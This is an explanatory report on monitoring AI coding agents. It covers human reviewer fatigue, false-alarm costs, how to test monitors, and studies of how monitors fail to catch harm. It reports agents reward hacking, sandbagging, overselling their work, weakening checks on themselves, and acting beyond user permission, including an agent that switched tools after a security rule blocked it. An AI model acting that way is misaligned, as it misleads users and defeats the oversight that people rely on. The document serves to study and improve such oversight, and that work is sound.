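A different line of research identified the gene behind these cells. In the 1940s, a laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had found a strain of mice, named scurfy, in which some males were born sick and lived only a few weeks. Their T cells were attacking their own organs. Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell narrowed the cause to a region with about 20 genes and found the mutation in the last one they checked, which they named Foxp3. When they bred scurfy mice that carried a working copy of the gene, the males stayed healthy.

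In 2001, Brunkow, Ramsdell and their colleagues showed that mutations in the human version of the gene, FOXP3, cause IPEX syndrome. This rare disease affects boys because the gene is on the X chromosome. Their immune systems attack several organs, and they die young without a stem cell transplant. In 2003, Sakaguchi's team showed that adding Foxp3 to ordinary T cells turns them into regulatory ones, and Ramsdell's group found that scurfy mice have no regulatory T cells. Brunkow, Ramsdell and Sakaguchi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

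Boys with IPEX still have a thymus that can delete self-reactive T cells, but deletion alone doesn't protect them from autoimmunity. People also need regulatory T cells to continuously restrain the self-reactive cells that remain. Mora and Walczak put regulatory T cells at about 5–10% of helper T cells and consider it an open question whether that is enough to prevent autoimmunity without other mechanisms.

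#### Restraining a monitor

Regulatory T cells restrain other immune cells, so their counterpart in a monitoring system is a control on the monitor's own responses. Three features of this restraint seem worth copying. It is active, since regulatory T cells multiply during an immune response. It is partly local, because cells that work by contact or by absorbing IL-2 affect their neighbours most. It is also at least partly reversible. When researchers remove regulatory T cells, self-reactive T cells start to multiply, so some of the restrained cells must have survived intact.

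An operator could limit a pause to the tool or project that triggered the alarm, and let it expire after an hour unless a reviewer renews it. The operator could also cap how many runs the monitor may end before someone checks whether the monitor is at fault. Then a bad update that made the monitor flag every run would end only a few of them.

Restraint can also protect the wrong target. According to the Nobel Prize account for general readers, some tumours attract large numbers of regulatory T cells, which shield the tumours from attack. Checkpoint drugs such as ipilimumab loosen this kind of restraint throughout the body, and clinical trials are testing antibodies meant to destroy the regulatory T cells inside tumours.

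A cap on how many runs the monitor can end would have the same weakness in a real incident involving many agents. Once the monitor reaches the cap, it should therefore pause any further runs it flags and call a person. Pauses should expire only where the possible harm is minor or reversible. The agents should not be able to relax any of these controls.

### How well people catch harmful actions

Pausing a run or asking the user helps only if the person who reviews the run notices the problem. Human reviewers also miss threats and raise false alarms, and researchers can measure both.

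In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. These rates don't measure how carefully people read the prompts, because if 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of prompts.

Planting a dangerous command is a better test. In Anthropic's study, paid testers refused about 17% of planted commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely explanation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful throughout.

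The study also shows how little the testers would have added to the monitor:

| | Testers refused | Testers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The monitor alone would have stopped 89.0% of the commands. Letting either the monitor or a tester stop a command would have raised that to 89.6%, and requiring both to agree would have cut it to 13%. A reviewer who knew that the monitor had flagged a command would presumably look harder than these testers did. Even so, letting a tired person overrule a monitor can do far more harm than leaving that person out.

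Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in the kind of work may explain some of the gap.

People do better when they expect threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About a third of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of those. Players also raised many false alarms. For example, 45% of the time they blocked a routine command that clears old build files.

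#### What reviewers need to see

Human review misses some threats because the approval prompt contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of the 105, the actions had run under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information, with a few reports involving both. Prompts usually show the command but not which files it will change.

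*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts make clear what an action will do and whether the user can reverse it. It also recommends separate options for refusing one action and for ruling out a whole approach. In the branch example, the agent can't tell from a plain "no" whether the user objects to deleting one colleague's branch or to deleting anything on the shared server.

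Experienced users may already be moving away from approving single actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than other users. Perhaps they watch the run and step in when it goes wrong. Users also reject plans far more often than single actions, so asking them to approve a plan may make better use of their attention than asking them to approve each command.

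#### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a larger effect in a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the banned items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. A harmful action with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) would be rarer still.

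Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when targets are rare, people usually raise fewer false alarms and also detect a smaller share of the targets. This suggests that they start to demand stronger evidence, and they also seem to stop searching sooner. Under the cost rule, a reviewer should demand more evidence when harm is rarer but less when a miss would be very harmful, and a bored reviewer may make only the first adjustment. Other misses are slips that people catch if they can correct their last answer, so a short delay before an approval takes effect could prevent some harm.

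It is hard to stop people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was adding short periods when targets were common and telling people whether they had found them, but this also raised false alarms.

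An operator could try this by planting batches of harmful actions in the review queue and immediately telling reviewers which ones they missed. The results would also give an estimate of the reviewers' miss rate. A monitor also helps, because it raises the share of reviewed cases that are harmful. In the earlier example of a million actions, 1 in 10,000 was harmful overall, compared with about 1 in 50 of those that auto mode flagged.

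#### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

In intensive care units, alarms greatly outnumber the problems that need action. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* counted 600,452 alarms from patient monitors in 31 days, or about one per occupied bed every 88 seconds. Staff acted on 5% of them. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a children's unit that had 2,176 alarms in one week, of which 68% were false, 26% came from staff handling the patient or equipment, and 5.5% led to a change in treatment. Responding to alarms takes up 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time, according to the review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*.

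The same review reports that as many as 85–99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant, but *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites figures of 15.3% false and 70.8% valid. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. An alarm can correctly report that a patient's blood pressure has crossed a limit even though the patient needs no treatment. Similarly, an agent monitor that correctly flags many trivial rule violations would have a low measured false-alarm rate, but its reviewers would still learn that most flags don't matter.

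Better instructions for handling alarms help a little. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses silenced, ignored or were slow to answer 61% of alarms before they received a manual, and 53% afterwards. Reducing unnecessary alarms may therefore do more than training people to respond to them.

#### How many hours of review a monitor creates

If a monitor checks N harmless actions a day, has a false-alarm rate f, and each review takes m minutes, its false alarms create

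N × f × m / 60

hours of work a day. For a million actions:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Hours at 30 seconds each | Hours at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% (auto mode's first stage) | 85,000 | 708 | 7,083 |
| 0.4% (both stages) | 4,000 | 33 | 333 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8 | 83 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.8 | 8 |

At 0.4%, a company would need about four full-time reviewers if they spent 30 seconds on each flag, and about 42 if they spent five minutes. This is why the audit budget often determines the threshold, and why auto mode sends most of its refusals back to the agent instead of to a person.

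Past some point, more human review can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each additional review, down to a floor of 20%. When the monitor sent this reviewer all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The fewest got through, 42%, when it sent the most suspicious 64% of actions and allowed the rest. For a reviewer who could do 50 reviews without mistakes, the best share to send rose to 72%.

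Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and didn't measure it in people, so the percentages are weak evidence about real reviewers. But the assumption matters a lot, because with a perfect reviewer, the simulation's best policy for the same monitor was to send almost everything for review.

### Blocking before the action or reviewing it afterwards

Only a check before the action can prevent irreversible harm, but it also delays harmless actions. Suppose each check takes two seconds, 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 83% of those. If a miss destroys 480 minutes of work, checking saves about 2.4 seconds per action on average, slightly more than the delay. If the user could undo the damage in five minutes, checking would save only about 0.02 seconds, so reviewing the work afterwards would waste much less time. An agent's waiting time is usually worth less than a person's,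 which favours checking somewhat more often than these figures suggest.

Auto mode similarly checks most commands before they run, but allows most edits inside the project folder because the user can review and reverse them later.

Human review before an action takes much longer than an automated check. If the user is asleep, one question can hold up an overnight run until morning. It makes sense to save such questions for actions that are severe, hard to reverse and not clearly authorised. People who see only those questions are also less likely to be tired when an important one arrives. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

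Reviewing an action afterwards doesn't delay the agent, and the reviewer can see what the action did. But the review has to happen before the harm becomes permanent. If a company keeps backups for seven days, a reviewer who finds a bad deletion on the eighth is too late to restore the data. Data theft is worse, because nobody can take the data back. Prompt injections usually cause harm so quickly that a later review can only limit the damage, for example by getting someone to change exposed passwords.

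An operator can sometimes avoid the choice by making the agent's action temporarily reversible. Holding outgoing email for ten minutes, or keeping deleted branches in a recovery area for a week, lets the agent keep working and gives a reviewer time to undo a mistake.

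## Testing a monitor and reading published results

The right response to a flag depends on how often the monitor is wrong, so an operator has to measure its errors before relying on it. Published tests can be hard to apply. For example, two tests of Claude Code's auto mode reported miss rates of 17% and 81%, mostly because the testers counted different things and used different methods to decide which actions were harmful.

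### Choosing a unit

A test can count actions, sessions or whole agents, and the unit should match the response to an alarm, as it should for a false-alarm limit. Recall also depends on the unit. If a monitor catches half of all harmful actions and its errors are independent, it will catch at least one harmful action in 87.5% of sessions that contain three.

Judging a whole agent is harder. If an agent misbehaves in 2 of its 100 sessions, a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate per session would raise about 6.5 flags on average, compared with 5 for an agent that never misbehaves. Chance alone moves these totals by about two in either direction, so someone has to read the flagged sessions, rather than just count them, to tell the agents apart.

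### Labelling the cases

*MALT* (2025) is a set of 10,919 agent runs from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. People reviewed 2,690 of them. METR presumes that the other 8,229 are harmless but expects that about 6% are not. A perfect monitor would flag that 6% and appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 6%, so nobody could use the unreviewed runs to check a 5% limit. METR reports its monitors' results only on the reviewed runs.

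Language models can label far more cases than people can, but less reliably. Pramod and colleagues had a model mark the message at which an agent first committed to something harmful. When two models labeled the same 40 runs, they chose exactly the same message 67.5% of the time. METR also used AI to read about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face breach. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes METR's warning that one of the models often accepted the agent's own view of events uncritically.

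### Pairing harmful runs with harmless ones

If all the harmful runs in a test involve email and all the harmless ones involve spreadsheets, a monitor can score well just by flagging email. Pairing each harmful run with a similar harmless one prevents this. *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* describes 550 such pairs, matched by task, format and model. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also pairs harmful and harmless cases, and reports both miss and false-alarm rates.

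Pramod and colleagues made 1,644 especially close matches, each by copying a harmful run up to some point and then having the agent refuse to continue. In some, the agent refused at the point where it would first have committed to harm. Monitors that judge the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of those runs on most of the models tested, even though their thresholds were meant to keep false alarms under 10%.

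Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. An operator worried about malicious users might want to see them anyway. Testers have to decide whether such flags count as false alarms before they label the cases, because the choice can change the false-alarm rate severalfold.

### Reporting recall, false alarms and uncertainty

A result should give recall at a stated false-alarm rate, with an interval around each, and both should come from cases that played no part in setting the threshold. If the monitor flags a share p of n cases, Wilson's formula gives the interval

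[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. A monitor that catches 9 of 14 harmful runs has a recall of 64%, but the interval runs from 39% to 84%. At a recall of about 80%, narrowing the interval to 10 points either way takes roughly 60 harmful cases, and narrowing it to 5 points takes roughly 250. For a false-alarm rate with no alarms in the test, the 3/n bound does the same job.

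Wilson's formula doesn't account for a monitor that gives different verdicts on the same action. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 24 harmful actions that an agent in Claude Code had proposed. Its monitor missed 13 of them the first time, then 10 and 16 when the researchers submitted the same actions twice more.

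Testers also have to decide how to count cases in which the monitor gives no verdict. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's monitoring model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of the 24 actions to 1. But the new model refused to judge any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action if its monitor gives no verdict. False alarms rose from 23 to 134 on 224 legitimate actions from another set of tasks, so the miss rate alone would have made the monitor seem much better than it was.

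The last step is to recalculate precision for the base rate that the operator expects.

### How accuracy, F1 and AUROC can mislead

Three common summary scores can favour the wrong monitor when harm is rare. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The third is AUROC. The table compares three monitors that output only yes or no. They check a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and reviewers can read 1,100 flags.

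| Monitor | Accuracy | F1 if half the test cases are harmful | AUROC | Harmful actions that reviewers find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 99.99% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Strict (80% recall, 0.1% false alarms) | 99.90% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 80 |
| Lax (99% recall, 5% false alarms) | 95.00% | 0.97 | 0.97 | About 2 |

The monitor that never flags anything scores highest on accuracy, because almost every action is harmless. The lax monitor scores highest on F1, because half of the test cases are harmful, which gives it a precision of 95%. On the million real actions, its precision is 0.2% and its F1 drops to 0.004, while the strict monitor's F1 drops to 0.14.

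AUROC doesn't change with the base rate, but it still ranks the lax monitor higher. For a monitor that answers only yes or no, AUROC equals (1 + recall − false-alarm rate) / 2. The lax monitor's recall is 19 points higher, which outweighs a false-alarm rate about 5 points higher. But in this test it catches only 19 more harmful actions while raising about 49,000 more false alarms. Reviewers who can read only 1,100 of its 50,000 flags will find about two harmful actions.

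### Detecting harm and detecting it in time

Even recall at a fixed false-alarm rate counts a flag that comes after the damage. In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on a set of about 6,200 runs and recorded when each monitor first raised a flag. In some of the harmful runs, a user spreads a harmful goal over several requests. In others, the agent follows planted instructions. They divide recall into three parts:

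recall = early flags + timely flags + late flags.

A flag is timely if it comes between the first harmful commitment and the completed harm, a period called the harm window. The table shows four of the monitors, all running on the model Gemma 4, with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless runs.

| What the monitor judges | Spread-out requests: recall | Timely | Planted instructions: recall | Timely |
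|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The purpose of all the requests so far | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | – |
| The agent's latest action, read with the full record | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes that a first step picks from the record | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor with the highest recall on spread-out requests also had the worst timing. Almost all of the flags that counted toward recall but were not timely came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that most were on preparatory steps. Only one came before anything harmful had appeared in the record.

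Giving early flags no credit is harsh, because a flag one message before the window opens could still prevent the harm, unlike a flag after a theft. Allowing four messages of leeway raised the timely share by 14 to 27 percentage points. The drawback of an early flag is that a reviewer may see too little evidence to confirm it, and so let the run continue.

Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold using the same runs they tested on, which raised the timely figures. When they fixed the threshold beforehand, the timely share for spread-out requests fell by about 12 points on average. A single model also wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools' replies, so real runs could give different results.

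These agents weren't trying to avoid detection. Trusted-monitoring experiments are a harder test, in which an untrusted agent may try to cause harm without being noticed and people can check only a small share of its activity, such as 2%.

#### When no threshold fits the budget

One of the monitors in the table has no usable threshold for planted instructions, because it gives its highest possible score to 63% of the harmless runs. In these runs, the agent reads the same planted text as in the harmful runs but ignores it. The monitor's score depends more on what people and tools have asked for than on what the agent does, so the text probably raises the score just as much whether or not the agent follows it.

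Pramod and colleagues call this a saturation floor. If a share φ of harmless runs ties at the top score, every threshold that flags anything has

false-alarm rate ≥ φ.

A threshold at the top score flags all the tied runs, and a lower one flags those and others. If φ is larger than the audit budget, no threshold can meet the budget.

Reviewers could still read a random sample of the tied runs. With 63% of harmless runs tied and a budget of 10%, they could read about one in six, so they would find at most about one in six of the harmful runs. Replacing a 10-point scale with a 100-point scale would help only if the monitor could tell the tied runs apart.

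A monitor that gives its top score to 2% of harmless runs would pass a test with a 10% limit on false alarms but be useless to a team that can review only 0.1% of activity. The simplest check is to count how many harmless runs get the top score before calculating anything else.

### Catching reward hacking and sandbagging

METR built MALT to test how well monitors detect reward hacking and sandbagging, both of which can spoil an evaluation. An agent sandbags when it hides its ability or does badly on purpose.

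The set includes 103 runs in which agents cheated without being prompted to. METR also looked for natural sandbagging but found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag in various ways. Another model then removed mentions of those instructions from the agent's reasoning. This produced most of the 1,505 prompted runs. The 1,014 runs that reviewers confirmed as harmless served as a comparison.

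The best monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, they caught 80–90% of the bad runs. Reading the agent's reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the code, but was crucial for sandbagging, which may leave no evidence elsewhere.

Recall could well be lower in real use. METR found some of the reward hacking by searching for odd scores and for words such as "cheating", so easy-to-spot cases are probably over-represented. It also warns that the prompted sandbagging is often obvious. The share of bad runs in MALT isn't a base rate, because METR went looking for them.

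Hall and Thompson repeated the test in October 2026 with two of METR's original monitoring models (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At the same false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest model caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to assess the logs, at least with METR's original prompt.

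Hall and Thompson also considered what these error rates would mean at scale. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports the result as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. With 98% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, that ratio implies that about 3.3% of runs are bad. Precision would be lower if misbehaviour were rarer.

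#### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

Hall and Thompson conclude that these monitors are better suited to estimating how often agents misbehave than to catching every case. An operator can correct the share of flagged runs for both kinds of error:

base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate).

If a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 6.7% of runs, about 2% of them are bad.

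This works much worse when misbehaviour is rare. If the false-alarm rate were really 4%, the same flags would imply a base rate of 3.1%, and if it were 6%, they would imply 0.8%. Having people check a random sample of the flags would help because it measures precision directly.

### Telling cheating from honest failure

Agents fail honestly far more often than they cheat, so a monitor that confuses the two will swamp its reviewers with false alarms. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, studied this with a simulated office task. The agent matches orders to delivery records and sees a score for the share of the work it has completed. The score can overstate the agent's real progress, either because the agent manipulated it or because the agent entered wrong figures in good faith. To label each run, a program replayed it, undid any manipulation in the final result and checked whether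 the score fell.

A small agent did the task 60 times. It tried to manipulate the score in 14 runs and failed honestly in 35.

| Monitor | Manipulation caught | Honest failures flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, second prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.80 |
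| A program with two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.98 |

Changing the prompt for the small Llama model mostly traded one kind of error for the other. Gemini, which is better at the task itself, separated cheating from honest failure more reliably. But there were only 14 cases of cheating, so the interval for its AUROC is wide, from 0.66 to 0.93. Its false-alarm rate on honest failures could be from 1% to 15%.

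The two rules did best because they described the only two kinds of manipulation that counted in this comparison. Kezendirane then tested 25 runs with a kind of manipulation that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. The rules and Gemini caught none of them, although Gemini usually described the agent's actions correctly. The Llama model flagged all 25 when given the full record and the first prompt, but each of its explanations described something that hadn't happened.

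A test set should therefore include kinds of harm that the monitor's designers didn't have in mind. The monitor's explanations are also worth checking, because a reviewer may dismiss a correct flag after finding that the reason given for it is false.

### How often agents misbehave in real coding sessions

To calculate precision, an operator needs a base rate from real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports on about 8,600 real sessions that the AI research organisation Transluce examined. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own work.

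The study looked for two behaviours. "Overselling" means leading the user to believe that work is more complete or better tested than it is. "Monitor evasion" means weakening or skipping a check on the agent's work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or the consequences were serious.

| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
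| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using written criteria for each behaviour. While developing the criteria, the team ran them on 100 random sessions, read cases marked severe and compared the verdicts with a small human-labelled set. A second model then argued against each severe verdict and decided whether it should stand. The team read the disagreements and revised the criteria again.

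This process was mainly meant to remove false alarms, and Zhang gives no error rates for the finished judges. Both facts matter because severe cases are so rare. If the judge for monitor evasion wrongly marked just 1% of harmless sessions as severe, false alarms would make up about half of the reported 1.9%. The true rate would also include any severe cases the judge missed.

The rates also depend heavily on which users the sessions come from. A session with no checks can't contain evasion, and one SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had detailed review rules for agents to break.

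An operator should therefore estimate its own base rate instead of borrowing one.

### Why auto mode has miss rates of both 17% and 81%

Anthropic's 17% figure comes from 52 overreaching actions in its employees' real work. The 81% figure comes from an outside stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which used 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance job, such as cleaning up branches. Each request had a clear goal but was deliberately vague about matters such as which items the agent could change. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's permission (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

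One difference is coverage. Anthropic measured how well the monitor judges the actions it receives. The stress test also counted actions that auto mode allows without consulting the monitor, which made up 36.8% of the total. For the whole system,

recall = share of harmful actions checked × recall on those actions.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports 142 harmful actions. The published rates imply that the monitor checked 91 of them, and it blocked 27. Because it checked 64% of the harmful actions and blocked 30% of those, its recall was about 19%. Of the 115 it missed, it never checked 51 and approved 64. If it had checked every action and judged equally well, it would still have missed about 70% of the harmful ones.

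The monitor also flagged 31.9% of the harmless actions it checked, slightly more than the 29.7% of harmful ones, so a flag on these tasks was no evidence of harm.

#### Rules that nobody had stated

The larger difference is in what counted as harmful. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three monitors missed 54% to 93% of the harmful actions. But 132 of the 143 harmful actions broke only rules that weren't in the user's request or the tool results. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files linked to a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit.

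The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, and had the monitors judge the same actions again:

| Product | Harmful actions missed, original request | With limits stated | Harmless actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

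False alarms and missed threats both fell, which moving a threshold can't achieve. The agents also improved. When they restarted the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a harmful action in 384 runs.

The stress test therefore mostly measures whether a monitor can guess limits that the user left out. This is still useful to know because people also leave limits out of real requests, such as "clean up old branches". A cautious monitor would block the action or ask when it couldn't tell. But the testers deliberately chose vague requests, so 81% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work. Anthropic's 17% may be too low for ordinary work because its 52 cases exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Neither test measured how often an operator's own users leave out such limits, which matters a great deal.

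Miss rates also give an incomplete comparison of the three products, because each monitor judged a different agent's actions. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 harmful actions and Codex's proposed 84. With the original requests, 10% of Claude Code's tasks ended with unauthorised changes, compared with 42% of Codex's and 19% of Qwen Code's. These percentages reflect the agent and the monitor together, which is what a user experiences.

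### Which results can be compared

Two recall figures are comparable only if they use the same unit, cover similar cases and were measured at about the same false-alarm rate. Few published results meet all three conditions. The last column gives the closest match for each result.

| Test | Unit | Data | False-alarm rate | Recall | Can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues, spread-out requests, latest action judged | Run | Synthetic runs | At most 10% | 94% (43% timely) | Other monitors on the same runs |
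| Pramod and colleagues, planted instructions, latest action judged | Run | Synthetic runs | At most 10% | 99.7% (95% timely) | Other monitors on the same runs |
| METR, reward hacking and sandbagging | Run | Evaluation tasks | 5% | 80–90% | Hall and Thompson's retest |
| Hall and Thompson, reward hacking | Run | METR's runs | 5% | Nearly all | METR's original test |
| Hall and Thompson, sandbagging | Run | METR's runs | 5% | About 80% | METR's original test |
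| Kezendirane, Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | Run | One simulated task | 57% of honest failures | 93% | Gemini on the same runs, but only with both error rates |
| Kezendirane, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Run | One simulated task | 3% of honest failures | 64% | Llama on the same runs, but only with both error rates |
| Zhang | Session | Real coding work | Not reported | Not reported | None, because it estimates base rates |
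| *Measuring the Permission Gate*, all actions | Action | Deliberately vague tasks | 20% | 19% | None, because it includes unchecked actions |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate*, checked actions | Action | Deliberately vague tasks | 32% | 30% | Yang and colleagues' result for Claude Code, loosely |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | Action | The same vague tasks | 37% | 46% | The stress test's checked actions, loosely |
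| Anthropic, auto mode | Action | Employees' real work | 0.4% | 83% | None |

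## Retuning as agents, tasks and threats change

A monitor's test results apply only while its agents keep doing roughly the same work and causing roughly the same kinds of harm. Harmless behaviour, harmful behaviour and the base rate can each change after the test. Each change needs a different fix, and an operator who looks only at the number of alarms can easily choose the wrong one.

### Telling the changes apart

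Suppose a monitor checks a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, with 80% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It raises about 1,080 flags a day, of which 80 are correct. The operator also plants test cases, which are staged harmful actions that the monitor should flag. Some imitate old incidents and others recent ones.

| What changes | Flags per day | Correct flags | Old planted cases caught | Recent planted cases caught |
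|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,080 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| New harmless work triples the false alarms | 3,080 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Half of the harm takes a form that the monitor can't recognise | 1,040 | 40 | 80% | 40% |
| The base rate halves | 1,040 | 40 | 80% | 80% |

Reviewers can't tell the last two rows apart, because correct flags fall from 80 to 40 in both. But the monitor misses 60 harmful actions a day in the first and only 10 in the second. An operator who plants the same test cases every year could conclude that harm has fallen when the monitor is missing a new kind of harm.

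When agents take on new kinds of harmless work, the monitor usually needs new training data. The operator could instead raise the threshold until false alarms fell back to 1,000 a day, but if all the harmless scores had shifted upwards, that would cut recall from 80% to about 69% under the equal-variance model. Training on examples of the new work may remove the false alarms without losing any recall, but retraining changes the scores, so the operator then has to reset the threshold.

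A new form of harm may need new training data or a new detector. New examples may be enough if the monitor already receives the relevant evidence, but they won't help if it doesn't. For instance, a monitor that sees only a build command can't learn whether that command will delete source code, so Caper runs the command first. Lowering the threshold helps only if the new harm still scores higher than most harmless work.

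If only the base rate changes, the operator needs a new threshold only if the old one was set by weighing missed threats against false alarms. In that case, when a rare harm becomes twice as common, the likelihood ratio that justifies a flag falls by about half. A threshold set to fit an audit budget can stay where it is. Some statistical guarantees depend on the mix of cases, and *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) warns that a change in that mix, or drift within a single run, can void them.

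### Coding agents that set off rules for human intruders

In 2026, security companies reported that harmless behaviour had clearly changed, with coding agents setting off rules the companies had written to catch human intruders. The figures here come from those companies, which sell detection products and choose which cases to publish.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days of data from Windows computers in June 2026. By number of machines, rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of the blocks that agents triggered, and rules against running suspicious code accounted for 28.8%.

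One of the rules, Exec_16a, is more than five years old. Sophos wrote it to catch malicious commands mildly disguised with a text-formatting trick in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language. Coding agents now write harmless commands with similar formatting, so Sophos revised the rule to raise fewer false alarms. The company doesn't report how many malicious commands the revised rule misses.

Sophos thinks another rule, Creds_3b, should keep firing. It blocks programs that decrypt credentials saved in a browser. A popular add-on for coding agents does this to control the browser, almost certainly for harmless reasons, but decrypting the credentials exposes them no matter which program does it.

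Some signs of an intruder are also much weaker evidence than they used to be. In one case, Codex was trying to download the official Python installer. When a rule blocked the Windows tool it was using, the agent switched to another, which a second rule blocked. According to Sophos, this persistence used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script. Harmless agents now do it routinely, so its likelihood ratio has fallen, and a monitor that still gives it the old weight will raise too many false alarms.

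*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reports on a larger set of alerts at customers of the security company Intezer. About 73,000 of 16.9 million alerts involved AI tools. Intezer classed 94.1% of these as noise and 5.8% as genuine risks, such as agents running with their permission checks turned off. Only 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, were real attacks, and none came from a company's own agent. A single rule at one customer produced 55% of the alerts that Intezer's system judged critical, after a coding agent set up its working environment in an ordinary way.

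The monthly number of AI-related alerts grew almost eightfold between February and June. A matching rise in agent activity would produce the same growth at a constant false-alarm rate. Fishbein doesn't report how much work the agents did, so we can't tell from the growth whether the rules became less accurate. She advises tuning the noisiest old rules first, and running agents in isolated environments so that analysts can tell an agent's actions from the user's.

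Ignoring every alert that a well-known coding agent sets off would go too far, though it would be the simplest fix. Elastic, another security company, describes a July 2026 session in which Claude Code, running on a developer's Mac, made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, logged in to it from outside and installed a background job to keep the connection open. Elastic concluded that the developer may just have been reaching a private dashboard, but the evidence also fitted something more serious. It recommends reading the whole session in such cases and keeping severe alerts open even when a trusted agent started the activity.

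### The feedback trap

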